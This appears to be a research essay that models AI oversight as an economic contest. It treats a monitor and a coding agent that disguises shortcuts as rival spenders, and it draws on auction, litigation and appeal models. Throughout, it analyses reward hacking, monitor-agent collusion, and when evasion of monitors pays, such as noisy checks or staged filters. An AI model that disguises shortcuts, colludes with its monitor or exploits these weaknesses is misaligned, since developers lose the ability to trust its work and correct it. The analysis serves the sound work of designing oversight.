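One explanation for overspending is that people make mistakes, and a larger budget lets them make more expensive ones. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where each person would spend 22.5 in equilibrium. People who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. The only two studies that found no significant overspending had also set low spending limits. But people with more money may be more willing to spend it, so the result doesn't show that mistakes caused the difference.

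Wrong guesses about the opponent can't explain the excess. In the two-sided contest for 100, a side that expects its opponent to spend anything other than 25 should spend less than 25. But people do seem to enjoy winning. In another of Sheremeta's experiments, after 30 rounds of competing for 120, participants could spend money to win a prize of zero, and more than 40% did.

An AI agent may not enjoy winning, but it could make mistakes, and a limit on its tokens or steps would limit how much it could waste through them. The laboratory results also suggest that contest models predict the direction of changes in spending more reliably than the amounts spent. In a later review, Sheremeta concluded that most predictions about what raises or lowers spending hold up despite the overspending, including the prediction that people spend more when the prize is larger.

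### Language models as contestants

There is much less evidence on how language models behave in contests. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed 15 studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, and found none on all-pay auctions or ratio-form contests. In guessing games, models tended to play closer to equilibrium than people did. Teo attributes this to models having read the textbook solutions to well-known games. If so, a model might spend exactly 25 when told it is in a contest for 100, but behave quite differently when the same incentives arise in a coding task.

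Ordinary auctions are the nearest well-studied case, although only the winner pays in them. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in seven auction settings, with instructions to maximise their profit. GPT-5-mini, the only model that reasoned at length before bidding, bid almost exactly at equilibrium when each bidder knew its own value for the item. Llama-3-8B, a small model, made errors several times larger than people's. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people tend to bid too much, but most of the models that made errors bid too little, so human overspending is a poor guide to what a model will do. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* found that ChatGPT and DeepSeek bidders also departed systematically from equilibrium in auctions where the item is worth the same to everyone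 but nobody knows its exact value.

Some contests fix each side's budget and test only how well it is used. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields, in this case nine states in an election. People's strategies did better than language models'. The result reflects skill at allocation and can't be used to estimate dissipation, because neither side could save what it didn't use.

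Instructions can greatly change how much agents spend. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language model agents played ten rounds of a bidding game. The researchers told them to signal cooperation by bidding well below the equilibrium and to punish anyone who exploited this. The agents cut their bids and settled close to the best outcome for the group. Between a monitor and a coding agent, the same behaviour would be collusion. Under the ratio form, if two equal sides each cut their spending from 25 to 1, they would save 48 between them, and half of all shortcuts would still pass. The overseer would be better off as long as the agent also kept its spending low, but if the agent raised its spending to 9 while the monitor stayed at 1, 90% of its shortcuts would pass.

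## What a gap in capability or stakes does to outcome and cost

A developer may use a small, cheap model to monitor a much more capable one, and a shortcut that the monitor misses may hurt the developer far more than it benefits the agent. Such gaps in effectiveness and stakes change who tends to win and how much the two sides spend.

### Unequal sides in equilibrium

As with equal sides, each side keeps spending until its last unit adds exactly 1 to its expected winnings. Under the ratio form, one more small unit raises the overseer's chance of winning by r·p1·p2/x1, where p2 is the overseen system's chance, 1 − p1. Multiplying this by the overseer's stake and setting the result equal to 1 gives the overseer's spending. The same steps give the overseen system's:

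x1 = r · V1 · p1 · p2

x2 = r · V2 · p1 · p2

Together they spend r(V1 + V2)p1p2. The two formulas differ only in the stake, so x1/x2 equals V1/V2. Putting this into the success function gives the odds that the overseer wins:

p1/p2 = (a1V1 / a2V2)^r

Stakes and effectiveness therefore count equally towards the outcome. A monitor half as effective as the agent per unit of computing still wins half the time if its stake is twice as large. The favourite is the side with the larger product of effectiveness and stake. Baik, in *Effort levels in contests with two asymmetric players*, showed that the less able side can be the favourite if it values the prize enough. For example, if r = 1, the monitor's stake V1 is 1,000, the agent's stake V2 is 100 and the agent is five times as effective, the monitor still wins two times in three.

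The two sides' relative spending doesn't depend on how effective each side is. With equal stakes, both spend the same amount even if one nearly always wins. Corchón proves this for any two-sided contest in which only the ratio of the efforts matters and each unit of effort costs the same. So if a monitor and an agent put equal amounts of computing into the contest, that suggests their stakes are similar, but either could be winning.

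### Why cost peaks when the sides are evenly matched

The product p1p2 is largest, at 0.25, when each side wins half the time. With fixed stakes, total spending therefore peaks when the sides are evenly matched and falls as either becomes more likely to win. Suppose r = 1 and both stakes are 100. The two sides together spend 50 at a capability ratio of 1, 37.5 at a ratio of 3, and about 16.5 at a ratio of 10. These totals are the same whichever side is more effective.

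A large gap in ability weakens both sides' incentives to spend, which economists call the discouragement effect (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2020, *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests*). Extra spending does little for an underdog that will probably lose anyway, and a favourite that will probably win doesn't need to spend much.

When the stakes differ, the peak comes at a different capability ratio. The next table uses V1 = 1,000, V2 = 100 and r = 1.

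| Capability ratio (a2/a1) | Overseer spends | Overseen system spends | Total | Overseer wins | Overseer's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.6 | 8.3 | 91 | 91% | 826 |
| 10 | 250 | 25 | 275 | 50% | 250 |
| 100 | 82.6 | 8.3 | 91 | 9% | 8 |

The overseer spends 82.6 both when it catches nearly everything and when it catches almost nothing. Falling oversight spending can therefore mean that the overseer is well ahead or that it has mostly given up. A developer could find out which by planting shortcuts and counting how many the monitor catches. Improving the monitor also provides a clue. If the improvement lowers the overseer's optimal spending, the overseer was already ahead, and if it raises it, the overseer was behind.

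Total spending also leaves out the loss when the wrong side wins. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) counts the difference between the two stakes as a loss whenever the prize goes to the side that values it less. In the example, that loss is 900 whenever the overseen system wins. Adding the average loss to spending gives a total cost of 173 at a capability ratio of 1, 725 at 10 and 909 at 100. Spending peaks at parity, but total cost keeps rising as the overseer falls behind.

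A change in stakes works differently from a change in effectiveness. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found that when the underdog's stake rises, both sides spend more. When the favourite's stake rises, the favourite spends more and the underdog spends less. Baik showed that total spending can then rise or fall. If the sides are equally effective and the overseer's stake rises from 100 to 1,000, the total rises from 50 to 91. If the overseer is three times as effective as the agent, the same increase lowers the total from 37.5 to 34.3, because the agent cuts back by more than the overseer adds.

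### How far the peak can be trusted

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the discouragement effect has "no robust theoretical foundation". They confirm that total spending peaks at parity when effectiveness multiplies effort in the ratio form, but regard this as a special case because the two sides do not usually cut back equally as the gap widens. They also construct a contest, with a different success function and rising marginal costs, in which the stronger side adds more effort than the weaker side withdraws, so the total is lowest when the sides are equal.

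As the gap in capability widens, the two sides can spend less in total yet produce more checking and disguise. In the example with stakes of 100, suppose the monitor's effectiveness stays at 1 while the agent's rises from 1 to 3 to 10. Total spending falls from 50 to 37.5 to 16.5, but total effective effort, which is the amount of checking and disguise produced, rises from 50 to 75 to 91.

Evidence from contests between people is mixed. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues ran two-player contests with unequal resources, unequal abilities or unequal outcomes. Contrary to the theory, total effort was highest when abilities were unequal, because disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively. Chowdhury and colleagues describe an experiment by Hart and colleagues in which unequal budgets lowered total effort but unequal prizes made no clear difference.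 Drugov and Ryvkin cite research showing that rivals perform worse against a star in golf and chess but better in sprinting and swimming.

Disadvantaged players may have spent more out of resentment. Training on rewards alone would give a policy no reason to do the same, but a language model trained on human writing might still imitate that resentment. Teo's review found no experiments on language models in ratio-form contests, so it is unclear whether an outmatched model would give up or try harder.

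### When the underdog sometimes stays out

If an unequal contest is too decisive, the spending formulas stop working. Under those formulas, an underdog's expected payoff is its stake times its chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − r × the favourite's chance of winning). If r times the favourite's chance is more than 1, the payoff is negative, and the underdog would do better to spend nothing. A pure equilibrium therefore exists only if

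r × (the favourite's chance of winning) ≤ 1

Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, gives an equivalent condition for unequal stakes, which also covers unequal effectiveness if each side's stake is multiplied by its effectiveness. The limit on r is 2 for equal sides, as before. It falls to about 1.25 when the favourite's product of effectiveness and stake is three times the other side's, and to 1.08 when it is ten times. The exponent of 1.28 from Hex would exceed the limit for a threefold advantage.

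Between this limit and r = 2, the favourite still spends the same amount every time, while the underdog randomises between one fixed amount and nothing. Suppose both stakes are 100, r = 1.5 and the monitor is three times as effective as the agent. The overseer then always spends 17.6. The agent spends 33.3 in about 53% of contests and nothing in the rest, and the overseer wins 82% of all contests. A developer who examined only a few attempts might see no disguise and wrongly conclude that the agent never competes.

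Above r = 2, both sides randomise, and their average spending is the same as in an all-pay auction. Ewerhart (2024), in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest*, proved that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies, so the model makes a single prediction. When the two sides are equally effective, the favourite spends on average half the underdog's stake, and the underdog spends on average the square of its own stake divided by twice the favourite's (Konrad, 2007, *Strategy in Contests*).

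To include effectiveness, let w be the underdog's effectiveness times its stake, divided by the same product for the favourite. Each side spends an average of w/2 of its own stake, and the favourite wins with probability 1 − w/2. For stakes of 100, the totals are as follows.

| Favourite's advantage | Total at r = 1 | Average total above r = 2 | Favourite wins at r = 1 | Favourite wins above r = 2 |
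|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Threefold | 37.5 | 33.3 | 75% | 83% |
| Tenfold | 16.5 | 10 | 91% | 95% |

Greater decisiveness (a higher r) doubles total spending when the sides are equal but reduces it when they are very unequal, because the weaker side has less hope of winning by luck. Sahm showed that as r rises, total spending first rises and then falls, and that it peaks at a lower r when the gap is wider. With a tenfold advantage, it peaks at an r of about 0.67. An overseer that is far ahead can therefore win more often and reduce total spending by making its checks less noisy, for instance by reading whole logs instead of short extracts. But an overseer that is far behind loses even more often when there is less noise.

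### What high reliability demands

Suppose a developer wants the monitor to catch 99% of shortcuts. That requires odds of 99 to 1, so the overseer's effective effort must be 99 times the agent's at r = 1, about 10 times at r = 2, and about 9,800 times at r = 0.5. Raising the catch rate to 99.9% requires a ratio of 999 at r = 1 and about 32 at r = 2.

At r = 1, both sides' best responses produce this result only if a1V1 is 99 times a2V2. The cost depends on where that advantage comes from. Suppose the sides start out equally effective, each with a stake of 100. If the monitor becomes 99 times as effective, each side spends only about 1. If instead the overseer's stake rises to 9,900, the overseer spends 98 and the agent about 1. If the agent's stake is cut to about 1, the overseer spends about 1 and the agent almost nothing. Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy cheap AI preferences would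 work this last way. These figures don't include the cost of building the better monitor or satisfying the preferences, so they don't show which route is cheapest overall.

A more decisive contest helps the overseer less than you would expect from the effort ratios. At r = 2, ten times the agent's effective effort gives a 99% catch rate, but a tenfold advantage in effectiveness and stake gives only 95%. The agent stays out of most contests, so the overseer has less reason to spend, and the agent wins half of the few it enters. The overseer needs a fiftyfold advantage to win 99% of the time. The 95% and fiftyfold figures assume that both sides choose their effort at the same time, and an overseer that can commit to its budget first may do better.

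### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991) observed in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller combatants often gain ground on richer ones because they have reason to put relatively more into the fight. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) give Vietnam as an example of a small nation defeating a larger one. By contrast, the discouragement effect suggests that weak opponents give up.

In Hirshleifer's account, each side divides limited resources between production and conflict, so whatever it puts into fighting is unavailable for production. Suppose the sides are equally effective and compete for everything that both produce, with r = 1, meaning that each side's expected share equals its share of the total fighting effort. If one side has 120 units and the other has 80, each puts 50 into the fight, which is 42% of the richer side's resources and 63% of the poorer side's. Together they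 produce 100, and each can expect to receive 50, so the richer side's lead disappears.

When one side has 160 units and the other has 40, the poorer side puts everything into the fight and can expect 49, compared with 61 for the richer side. Hirshleifer noted that decisiveness limits this paradox. At r = 4, the richer side can expect about 5.5 times as much as the poorer side, so its fourfold lead grows.

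A coding agent with a fixed number of steps faces a similar choice between doing the task and disguising a shortcut. An agent that can't solve the task honestly loses little by using every step for disguise, whereas a better programmer gives up work that would have earned a reward. A weak programmer may therefore put more effort into disguise than its overall ability suggests. The comparison is loose, since a monitor and an agent usually compete over whether one attempt passes rather than over their combined output.

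### When stakes grow with capability

The peak at parity assumes fixed stakes, which is doubtful for AI. A more capable agent could do more damage when a disallowed behaviour gets past the overseer, which raises the overseer's stake. The agent's stake may grow too if it has goals that a successful evasion would serve. If it is only a policy shaped by training rewards, its stake stays the same unless the developer changes the reward.

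The table shows total spending at r = 1, with the overseer's chance of winning in brackets. Each stake starts at 100 and either stays there or grows in proportion to the capability ratio.

| Capability ratio (a2/a1) | Both stakes fixed | Only the overseer's grows | Only the overseen system's grows | Both grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| 3 | 37.5 (25%) | 100 (50%) | 36 (10%) | 112.5 (25%) |
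| 10 | 16.5 (9%) | 275 (50%) | 10.8 (1%) | 165 (9%) |

If only the overseer's stake grows, the overseer spends enough to keep winning half the time, and total spending rises steadily. If only the overseen system's stake grows, the overseer falls behind even faster than with fixed stakes, and total spending becomes low because the overseer has largely given up. If both stakes grow, the overseer loses more often but total spending rises, which reverses the main result. Spending still falls as a share of either side's stake, from 50% to 16.5%.

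Effort can also change the value of winning. In *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, Betto and Thomas found that in such contests, a player who has higher costs and values the prize less sometimes gets the larger payoff. For example, an AI agent that heavily disguises a shortcut might make it less useful, even if the shortcut passes review.

The reversal also depends on how quickly the stakes grow. If both sides' stakes grow only with the square root of the capability ratio, total spending still peaks, but at a ratio of 3 instead of 1. At r = 1, if both stakes grow at the same rate, total spending eventually falls only if they grow more slowly than the capability ratio.

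## Lawsuit models: spending when one side is in the right

Whether a monitor catches a shortcut depends on the evidence the shortcut leaves, as well as on capability and stakes. An agent that downloads a published fix leaves a network request in its log, while an agent that reproduces the fix from memory may leave nothing unusual. The download is easier to catch even if both agents are equally capable and put equal effort into disguise. Models of lawsuits include this kind of advantage as "the merits", the advantage a side has before anyone spends because the facts and the law favour it. The overseer corresponds to the plaintiff, who makes the accusation, and the overseen system to the defendant, who denies it. The models also assume that the two sides, rather than the judge, do the investigating.

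### Adding merits to the formula

Braeutigam, Owen and Panzar (1984), in *An Economic Analysis of Alternative Fee Shifting Systems*, made the plaintiff's chance of winning depend on the merits and both sides' legal spending, but did not specify a formula. Katz (1988), in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, derived one from a description of how a judge decides. Each side's spending on research produces arguments, with diminishing returns. The merits, M, are the number of arguments the plaintiff has before doing any research, and M is negative if the facts favour the defendant. The plaintiff wins if its arguments from research plus M exceed the defendant's arguments plus a random term, which represents luck and the judge's own attitudes.

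If arguments grow with the logarithm of spending and the random term follows a logistic curve, this rule becomes the ratio form with a weight on the plaintiff's side:

p1 = μx1^r / (μx1^r + x2^r), where μ = exp(M)

A 1999 model by Farmer and Pecorino also used a weight on one side, according to Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*. In Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, the merits are the defendant's degree of fault, F, a number between 0 and 1. Friehe and Wohlschlegel (2018), in *Rent Seeking and Bias in Appeals Systems*, restate that version as

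p1 = Fx1^r / (Fx1^r + (1 − F)x2^r)

The three models agree here, since μ equals F/(1 − F). F is the easiest to interpret, because it is the plaintiff's chance of winning when both sides spend the same. Merits of 0.9 correspond to a μ of 9, or a lead of about 2.2 arguments in Katz's units.

Merits multiply the odds but don't change how much a small percentage increase in spending improves them. Each side's equilibrium spending is therefore still r times its stake times p1p2, as in a contest without merits. When both stakes are V and both sides are equally effective, they spend the same amount, so p1 equals F and

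x1 = x2 = rVF(1 − F)

With r = 1 and a prize of 100, each side spends 25 when F is 0.5, 9 when F is 0.9 and about 1 when F is 0.99. As with a lead in effectiveness, the stronger side spends the same as the weaker one but wins more often.

Hirshleifer and Osborne judge outcomes by two standards. One is justice, which they define as the plaintiff's success matching the defendant's fault, and the other is low total cost. Two equally matched sides meet the standard of justice whatever the value of r, although a higher r makes the result more expensive. With unequal sides, the odds become

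p1/p2 = [F/(1 − F)] × (a1V1/a2V2)^r

The first factor reflects the facts, and the second reflects money and skill, which count for more as decisiveness, r, rises. Suppose F is 0.9 but the agent's product of effectiveness and stake is ten times the monitor's. The monitor wins 74% of the time at r = 0.5 but only 47% at r = 1, where it is the underdog despite having the better case.

### Favourites deter and underdogs provoke

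Katz shows that in equilibrium the two sides of a lawsuit can't both respond to the other's extra spending by spending more, although lawyers often say that they do. An extra argument matters most in a close case, where a little luck could decide the outcome. Extra spending by the favourite makes the case less close, which gives the underdog less reason to spend. If the underdog spends more, the case becomes closer and the favourite spends more too.

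Suppose r = 1, the prize is 100 and F is 0.9. Each side then spends 9. If the overseer raises its spending to 10, the agent's best response falls from 9 to 4.9, and it reaches zero when the overseer spends about 11.1. If the agent raises its spending to 10 instead, the overseer's best response rises only from 9 to 9.4. Katz concludes that the favourite has more reason than the underdog to commit its spending in advance.

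Katz also finds that a rise in one side's legal costs always lowers its chance of winning, even after the opponent adjusts. This supports the view that companies that go to court regularly have a systematic advantage over people who go once, because going regularly gives them cheaper legal services or more at stake.

Noise can raise spending when the merits are lopsided, as it can when abilities are. Katz varies the size of the random term, and in the logarithmic version doubling it halves both r and M. If a case starts with merits of 0.99 and r = 1, this doubling raises each side's spending from about 1 to about 4 and lowers the stronger side's chance of winning from 99% to 91%. So if a monitor becomes less reliable, disguising violations that used to be obvious can become worthwhile.

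### Evidence as the merits of a violation

In oversight, the natural counterpart of a case's merits is how much evidence a violation leaves before anyone investigates. F would be the share of such violations that the monitor catches when its effective effort equals the agent's. It depends on the type of violation and the environment, not on the monitor or the agent, so a developer can raise it without improving the monitor, for instance by logging every network request.

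More evidence can either lower or raise total spending. At r = 1 with a prize of 100, moving F from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts total spending from 50 to 18. Moving F from 0.1 to 0.5 raises it from 18 to 50, because the contest becomes close. The overseer still gains in the second case, since its chance of winning rises from 10% to 50% and its expected winnings net of spending rise from 1 to 25.

Merits in this sense differ from guilt. An agent that copied a fix from memory broke the rules just as surely as one that downloaded it, but F is lower in the first case. Under Hirshleifer and Osborne's standard of justice, a 10% catch rate would be acceptable for a violation with merits of 0.1, which no developer would want. Friehe and Wohlschlegel note a similar problem in law. In some settings, people take the most care if a court always holds the defendant liable when carelessness is more likely than not.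 A success rate equal to F would then be too low for strong cases.

The formula also treats an innocent party badly, since a side that spends nothing is certain to lose even if it is honest. Osório and Luppi avoid this by limiting what money can do. In their model, each side's arguments have a fixed strength, s1 or s2, between one half and 1. The rest of each argument is weak, and the opponent can turn it to its own use:

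p1 = (s1x1 + (1 − s2)x2) / (x1 + x2)

The overseer's chance of winning always lies between 1 − s2 and s1. If s1 is 0.6, an honest agent that spends nothing still goes free 40% of the time. When each side pays its own costs, this formula gives spending of (s1 + s2 − 1)V/4 each, which is less than V/4 unless both sides' arguments are perfect. The idea also suits oversight because an elaborate cover story gives a monitor more statements to check against the log.

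### Who pays the legal bill

In the calculations so far, each side has paid its own costs, which lawyers call the American rule. Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs. The overseer's expected payoff is then

p1V − (1 − p1)(x1 + x2)

Suppose the sides are equal and F is 0.5. If both spend x, a further unit raises the overseer's chance of winning by r/(4x). Winning is now worth V + 2x, because the winner also avoids both bills. The unit itself costs only 1/2 on average, since the overseer pays for it only if it loses. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

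r(V + 2x)/(4x) = 1/2, so x = rV/(2(1 − r))

Under the American rule, each side spends rV/4. At r = 0.5, the English rule raises each side's spending from V/8 to V/2, and total spending from a quarter of the prize to all of it. As r approaches 1, spending under the English rule grows without limit. At r = 1 there is no equilibrium, because another unit of spending always adds more than its expected cost of 1/2. Gong and McAfee, in *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules*, find that the English rule makes winning a trial worth more, and conclude that lawyers always benefit from it.

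Under the English rule, a side can no longer avoid a loss by spending nothing, because the loser pays the winner's legal costs. The only sure way to avoid those costs is to stay out of the trial, so the plaintiff must not sue or the defendant must pay the claim. When the sides are equal, each expects V/2 − x from a trial, so it takes part only if x is at most V/2, which requires r to be at most 0.5.

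Osório and Luppi regard this as a failure of the standard formula, because disputes do reach trial in countries with the English rule. Their own formula keeps spending finite. With r = 1 and argument strengths of two-thirds, each side spends V/4 under the English rule and V/12 under the American rule.

Another explanation is that courts rarely shift the whole bill. Chen (2018), in *Essays on Civil Litigation and Contest Theory*, cites a 2009 survey of how much of their actual costs winners fail to recover. The gap was 25% in England, 30–45% in Australia and 33–50% in Singapore. If the loser pays a share c of the winner's costs, the same steps give

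x = rV/(4 − 2c(1 + r))

The table shows the two sides' combined spending as a share of the prize when F is 0.5. Equal sides would take part only where this share is 100% or less.

| Decisiveness (r) | Each pays its own | Loser pays half the winner's costs | Loser pays three-quarters | Loser pays all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 18% | 24% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 57% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 67% | 109% | 300% |
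| 1 | 50% | 100% | 200% | No limit |

Shifting the last quarter of the bill has the largest effect. At r = 0.5, going from no shifting to three-quarters adds 32 percentage points, and going from three-quarters to full shifting adds another 43.

A cap on what the loser repays also restrains spending. In *Rent-Seeking and Litigation* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2015), each side bears its own costs above the cap. With r = 0.5, a prize of 100 and a cap of 10, each side spends 15 under their payoff formulas, compared with 12.5 under the American rule and 50 with no cap. Carbonara and colleagues find that limited fee shifting reduces the number of lawsuits and may reduce expected spending overall.

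### Cost shifting and unequal cases

Under the full English rule, the favourite expects to recover its costs and so spends more than the underdog. For r below 1, the odds that the overseer wins become F/(1 − F) raised to the power 1/(1 − r), while total spending is rV/(1 − r) regardless of the merits. At r = 0.25, a side with merits of 0.6 wins 63% of the time instead of 60%, and total spending on a trial with a prize of 100 is 33 instead of 12.

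The English rule makes the contests that take place more expensive, but it also makes contests rarer by discouraging weak cases. Under the American rule with r at or below 1, both sides gain by taking part, however lopsided the merits are. Under the English rule with r = 0.25, both sides take part only if F is between about 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, the weaker side gives up beforehand and nobody spends anything.

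Chen reaches similar conclusions without choosing a particular formula for the chance of winning. In his model, letting the winner recover a larger share of its costs makes the outcome more predictable, and it raises total spending if the sides are fairly balanced. Chen cites a British natural experiment from 2017 as the most recent evidence that more cost shifting raises legal costs. He also finds that a small amount of shifting lowers spending when the case is already very one-sided. In the ratio form with r = 1 and merits of 0.95, letting the winner recover a tenth of its costs cuts total spending from 9.5 to about 9.3.

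*Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 2000) reaches much the same ranking with a very different model. Neither side has the stronger case, each knows only its own valuation of the disputed asset, and whoever spends more always wins. The only feature of the cost rule that affects average total spending is the share of its own costs that the winner bears, and halving that share doubles the total.

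For example, if valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the two sides spend an average total of 33 under the American rule, which is half the asset's average value to the winner. The average total rises to 67 if the loser pays half the winner's costs, and is infinite under the English rule, where the loser pays all of them. Someone who values the asset at 50 would spend 12.5 under the American rule and 33 under the English rule. Someone who values it at 90 would spend about 40 and 1,620 respectively.

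Baye and colleagues find that rules that make trials cheaper also make suing more attractive, so they may not lower the total cost to society. They also examine a 1991 proposal from a White House council chaired by Vice President Dan Quayle, which would have required losers to reimburse winners up to the amount the losers had spent themselves. Average spending and the incentive to sue would have been the same as under the American rule, because winners would still have paid the full cost of their own lawyers.

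### What loser-pays could mean for an AI system

The closest match is a contractor who uses a coding agent. A client could charge the contractor for the full cost of any review that uncovers cheating, and pay for the contractor's time if an accusation proves false. When training a policy, a developer could subtract the monitor's computing cost from the reward whenever the monitor catches a shortcut. The developer would still pay both computing bills, so this would change only what training encourages.

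The English rule, under which the loser pays the winner's costs, can apply to AI oversight only when the overseer wins. Unlike a losing party in court, a developer isn't told when a shortcut has passed, so the overseen system could never collect its costs after a successful evasion. One of the four rules that Braeutigam and colleagues model is one-way in this sense. A losing defendant pays both sides' costs, while a losing plaintiff pays only its own.

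Combining their payoff formulas with the ratio form shows what this rule would do. If r = 0.5, F = 0.5 and both stakes are 100, the overseer spends about 45 and the agent 17, compared with 12.5 each under the American rule, and the overseer wins 62% of the time instead of half. But the agent's expected gain from attempting the shortcut falls from 37.5 to −6.5, so its best choice is not to try.

A fixed penalty could also deter the attempt, and it would not give the overseer a reason to spend more. Suppose each side pays its own costs, r = 1, and a shortcut that passes is worth 100 more to the agent than one the monitor catches. After subtracting spending on disguise, an attempt is worth 100 × (1 − F)² more to the agent, on average, than getting caught. That is 25 when F is 0.5 and 1 when F is 0.9. The agent does better to behave if getting caught is worse than not trying by more than this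 amount. A very small penalty is therefore enough to deter violations that leave a lot of evidence, but not those that leave little.

Both results depend on the agent expecting the overseer to spend. A plaintiff files a suit before paying for the trial, so both sides know there is a dispute, but an overseer has to spend before it knows whether there is anything to find. Penalties that stopped every attempt would therefore restart the cycle in Agarwal and colleagues' game between solver and auditor.

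### Appeals and second reviews

An overseer could send a disputed decision to a second reviewer, much as a losing party appeals to a higher court. Friehe and Wohlschlegel model appeals as a second contest in which the first verdict counts as part of the merits. Suppose the plaintiff's merits are 0.7 and the appeals court weighs those merits and the verdict equally. The plaintiff's merits on appeal are then 0.85 if it won the trial and 0.35 if it lost.

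This makes the first trial more important to the favourite, here the plaintiff. If the plaintiff wins, the appeal is lopsided and therefore cheap, but if it loses, the appeal is closer and more expensive. The defendant has less to gain from winning the trial, since that would only lead to an expensive appeal. With a prize of 100, r = 1 in both courts, no court fees and an appeal in every case, the first trial is worth 60 to the plaintiff and 40 to the defendant. The plaintiff spends more and wins the trial 78% of the time. It wins the whole dispute 74% of the time, compared with 70% if there were no appeals.

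Total spending rises from 42 to 47 in this example, but it falls to 28 if effort matters much less on appeal (r = 0.25). Both sides spend less on the first trial because it no longer settles everything, and they spend little on the appeal. Adding a second review that is mostly a re-reading of the existing record could therefore lead to less total spending than a single review in which both sides put in their full effort.

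The tilt towards the favourite raises the overseer's catch rate for violations with stronger evidence (merits above 0.5) and lowers it for the rest. A second review would most need to catch the violations in this second group, because they are hard to see.

### Trials split into stages

In some cases, a plaintiff must win on several issues, such as fault and damage. A court can decide the issues together, or one at a time, stopping as soon as the plaintiff loses one. De Mot, Luppi and Parisi (2015), in *Are Sequential Trials Really Better than Unitary Trials?*, show that deciding the issues one at a time favours the defendant.

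Suppose a case has two issues, each with merits of 0.7, and that r = 1 and the prize is 100. If the court decides both issues together, each side spends 29.4 and the plaintiff wins 49% of the time. If it decides them one at a time, each side expects to spend 21 on the second stage, which the plaintiff would win 70% of the time. Reaching that stage is therefore worth 49 to the plaintiff but would cost the defendant 91, so the defendant spends 22 on the first stage and the plaintiff only 12. The plaintiff's overall chance of winning falls to 39%.

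In this example, splitting the trial reduces average total spending only slightly, from 58.8 to 57.9. A split trial saves money when the plaintiff loses the first issue, because the court never hears the second, but extra spending on the first stage offsets nearly all of that saving. De Mot and colleagues conclude that neither procedure is better in every case.

Many oversight systems have the same structure, in which a cheap filter picks out suspicious attempts and a stronger reviewer must confirm each one before the developer acts. The overseer must succeed at both stages, so the agent has more reason to focus on disguising its attempts from the filter. If either check alone can block the work, the agent must get past both, and by the same reasoning the advantage shifts to the overseer.

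### Evidence from real cases

Litigation is expensive, but figures on actual spending are hard to compare with the models. Chen cites a 2016 survey by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in which corporate lawyers around the world reported median annual litigation spending of $1 million. Katz reports that the annual budget of the American federal courts rose from $48 million in 1960 to $503 million in 1979. Neither figure measures dissipation, because neither includes the amount at stake. Chen also repeats an American judge's recollection of a case where spending can be compared with the stake, in which a husband spent millions to keep his wife from having a painting that later sold for less than half a million. Spite probably explains the husband's spending better than any equilibrium does.

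Appeals courts uphold the great majority of the verdicts they review, according to studies cited by Friehe and Wohlschlegel. Their model predicts this pattern, but a reluctance among judges to overrule colleagues would also produce it.

The central prediction, that close cases cost more, is hard to test with court cases. Katz points out that closeness has no objective measure and that the cases that reach trial are not typical of disputes. Baye and colleagues cite evidence that the stages before trial remove many lopsided cases, which would leave too little variation to show the effect clearly.

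A developer could run a cleaner test by planting shortcuts that leave different amounts of evidence. The catch rate when the monitor and the agent have equal effective effort gives F for each type of shortcut, and the change in that rate when one side's budget changes gives r. For example, if a monitor caught 75% of one type and then 86% after its effective effort doubled, the odds of a catch would have risen from 3 to about 6, so r would be about 1.

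## Two advocates or one investigator: court procedure and AI debate

In the lawsuit models, the two parties gather the evidence and a passive judge decides between them. English and American courts work roughly like this, in what is called the adversarial system. In much of continental Europe, judges do most of the investigating, in what is called the inquisitorial system. Economists have long disagreed about which system costs less and makes fewer mistakes. AI developers have a similar choice between asking one monitor to find out what an AI system did and having two AI systems argue about it.

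### Tullock's case for the investigating judge

Tullock thought that adversarial trials wasted most of what the parties spent on them. Zywicki quotes his main example in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. In an American case, each party supplies 45% of the resources and the government supplies 10%. Only one party is in the right, so 55% of the resources support the correct verdict and 45% oppose it. In a European court, the government supplies 90% and each party 5%, so 95% support the correct verdict. Tullock also expected the two parties together to spend about as much as the case was worth, which is twice what the ratio form predicts for equal sides at r = 1.

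The example assumes that a dollar spent misleading a court has as much effect as a dollar spent informing it. If that is true, and the chance of a correct verdict equals the share of resources behind it, the American court is right 55% of the time and the European court 95%. But the facts usually help the side that is in the right. If that side has merits of 0.9, the figures become 92% and 99%. The investigating judge still does better, but by about 8 percentage points instead of 40.

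Tullock also assumed that judges would investigate well. He argued that they have no reason to prolong a case, because they have to sit through it. Zywicki points out that this could make them stop too early, since looking further takes their own time and effort, while a wrong verdict harms other people. When the judge has done all the investigating, it is also hard for anyone else to tell what the judge missed.

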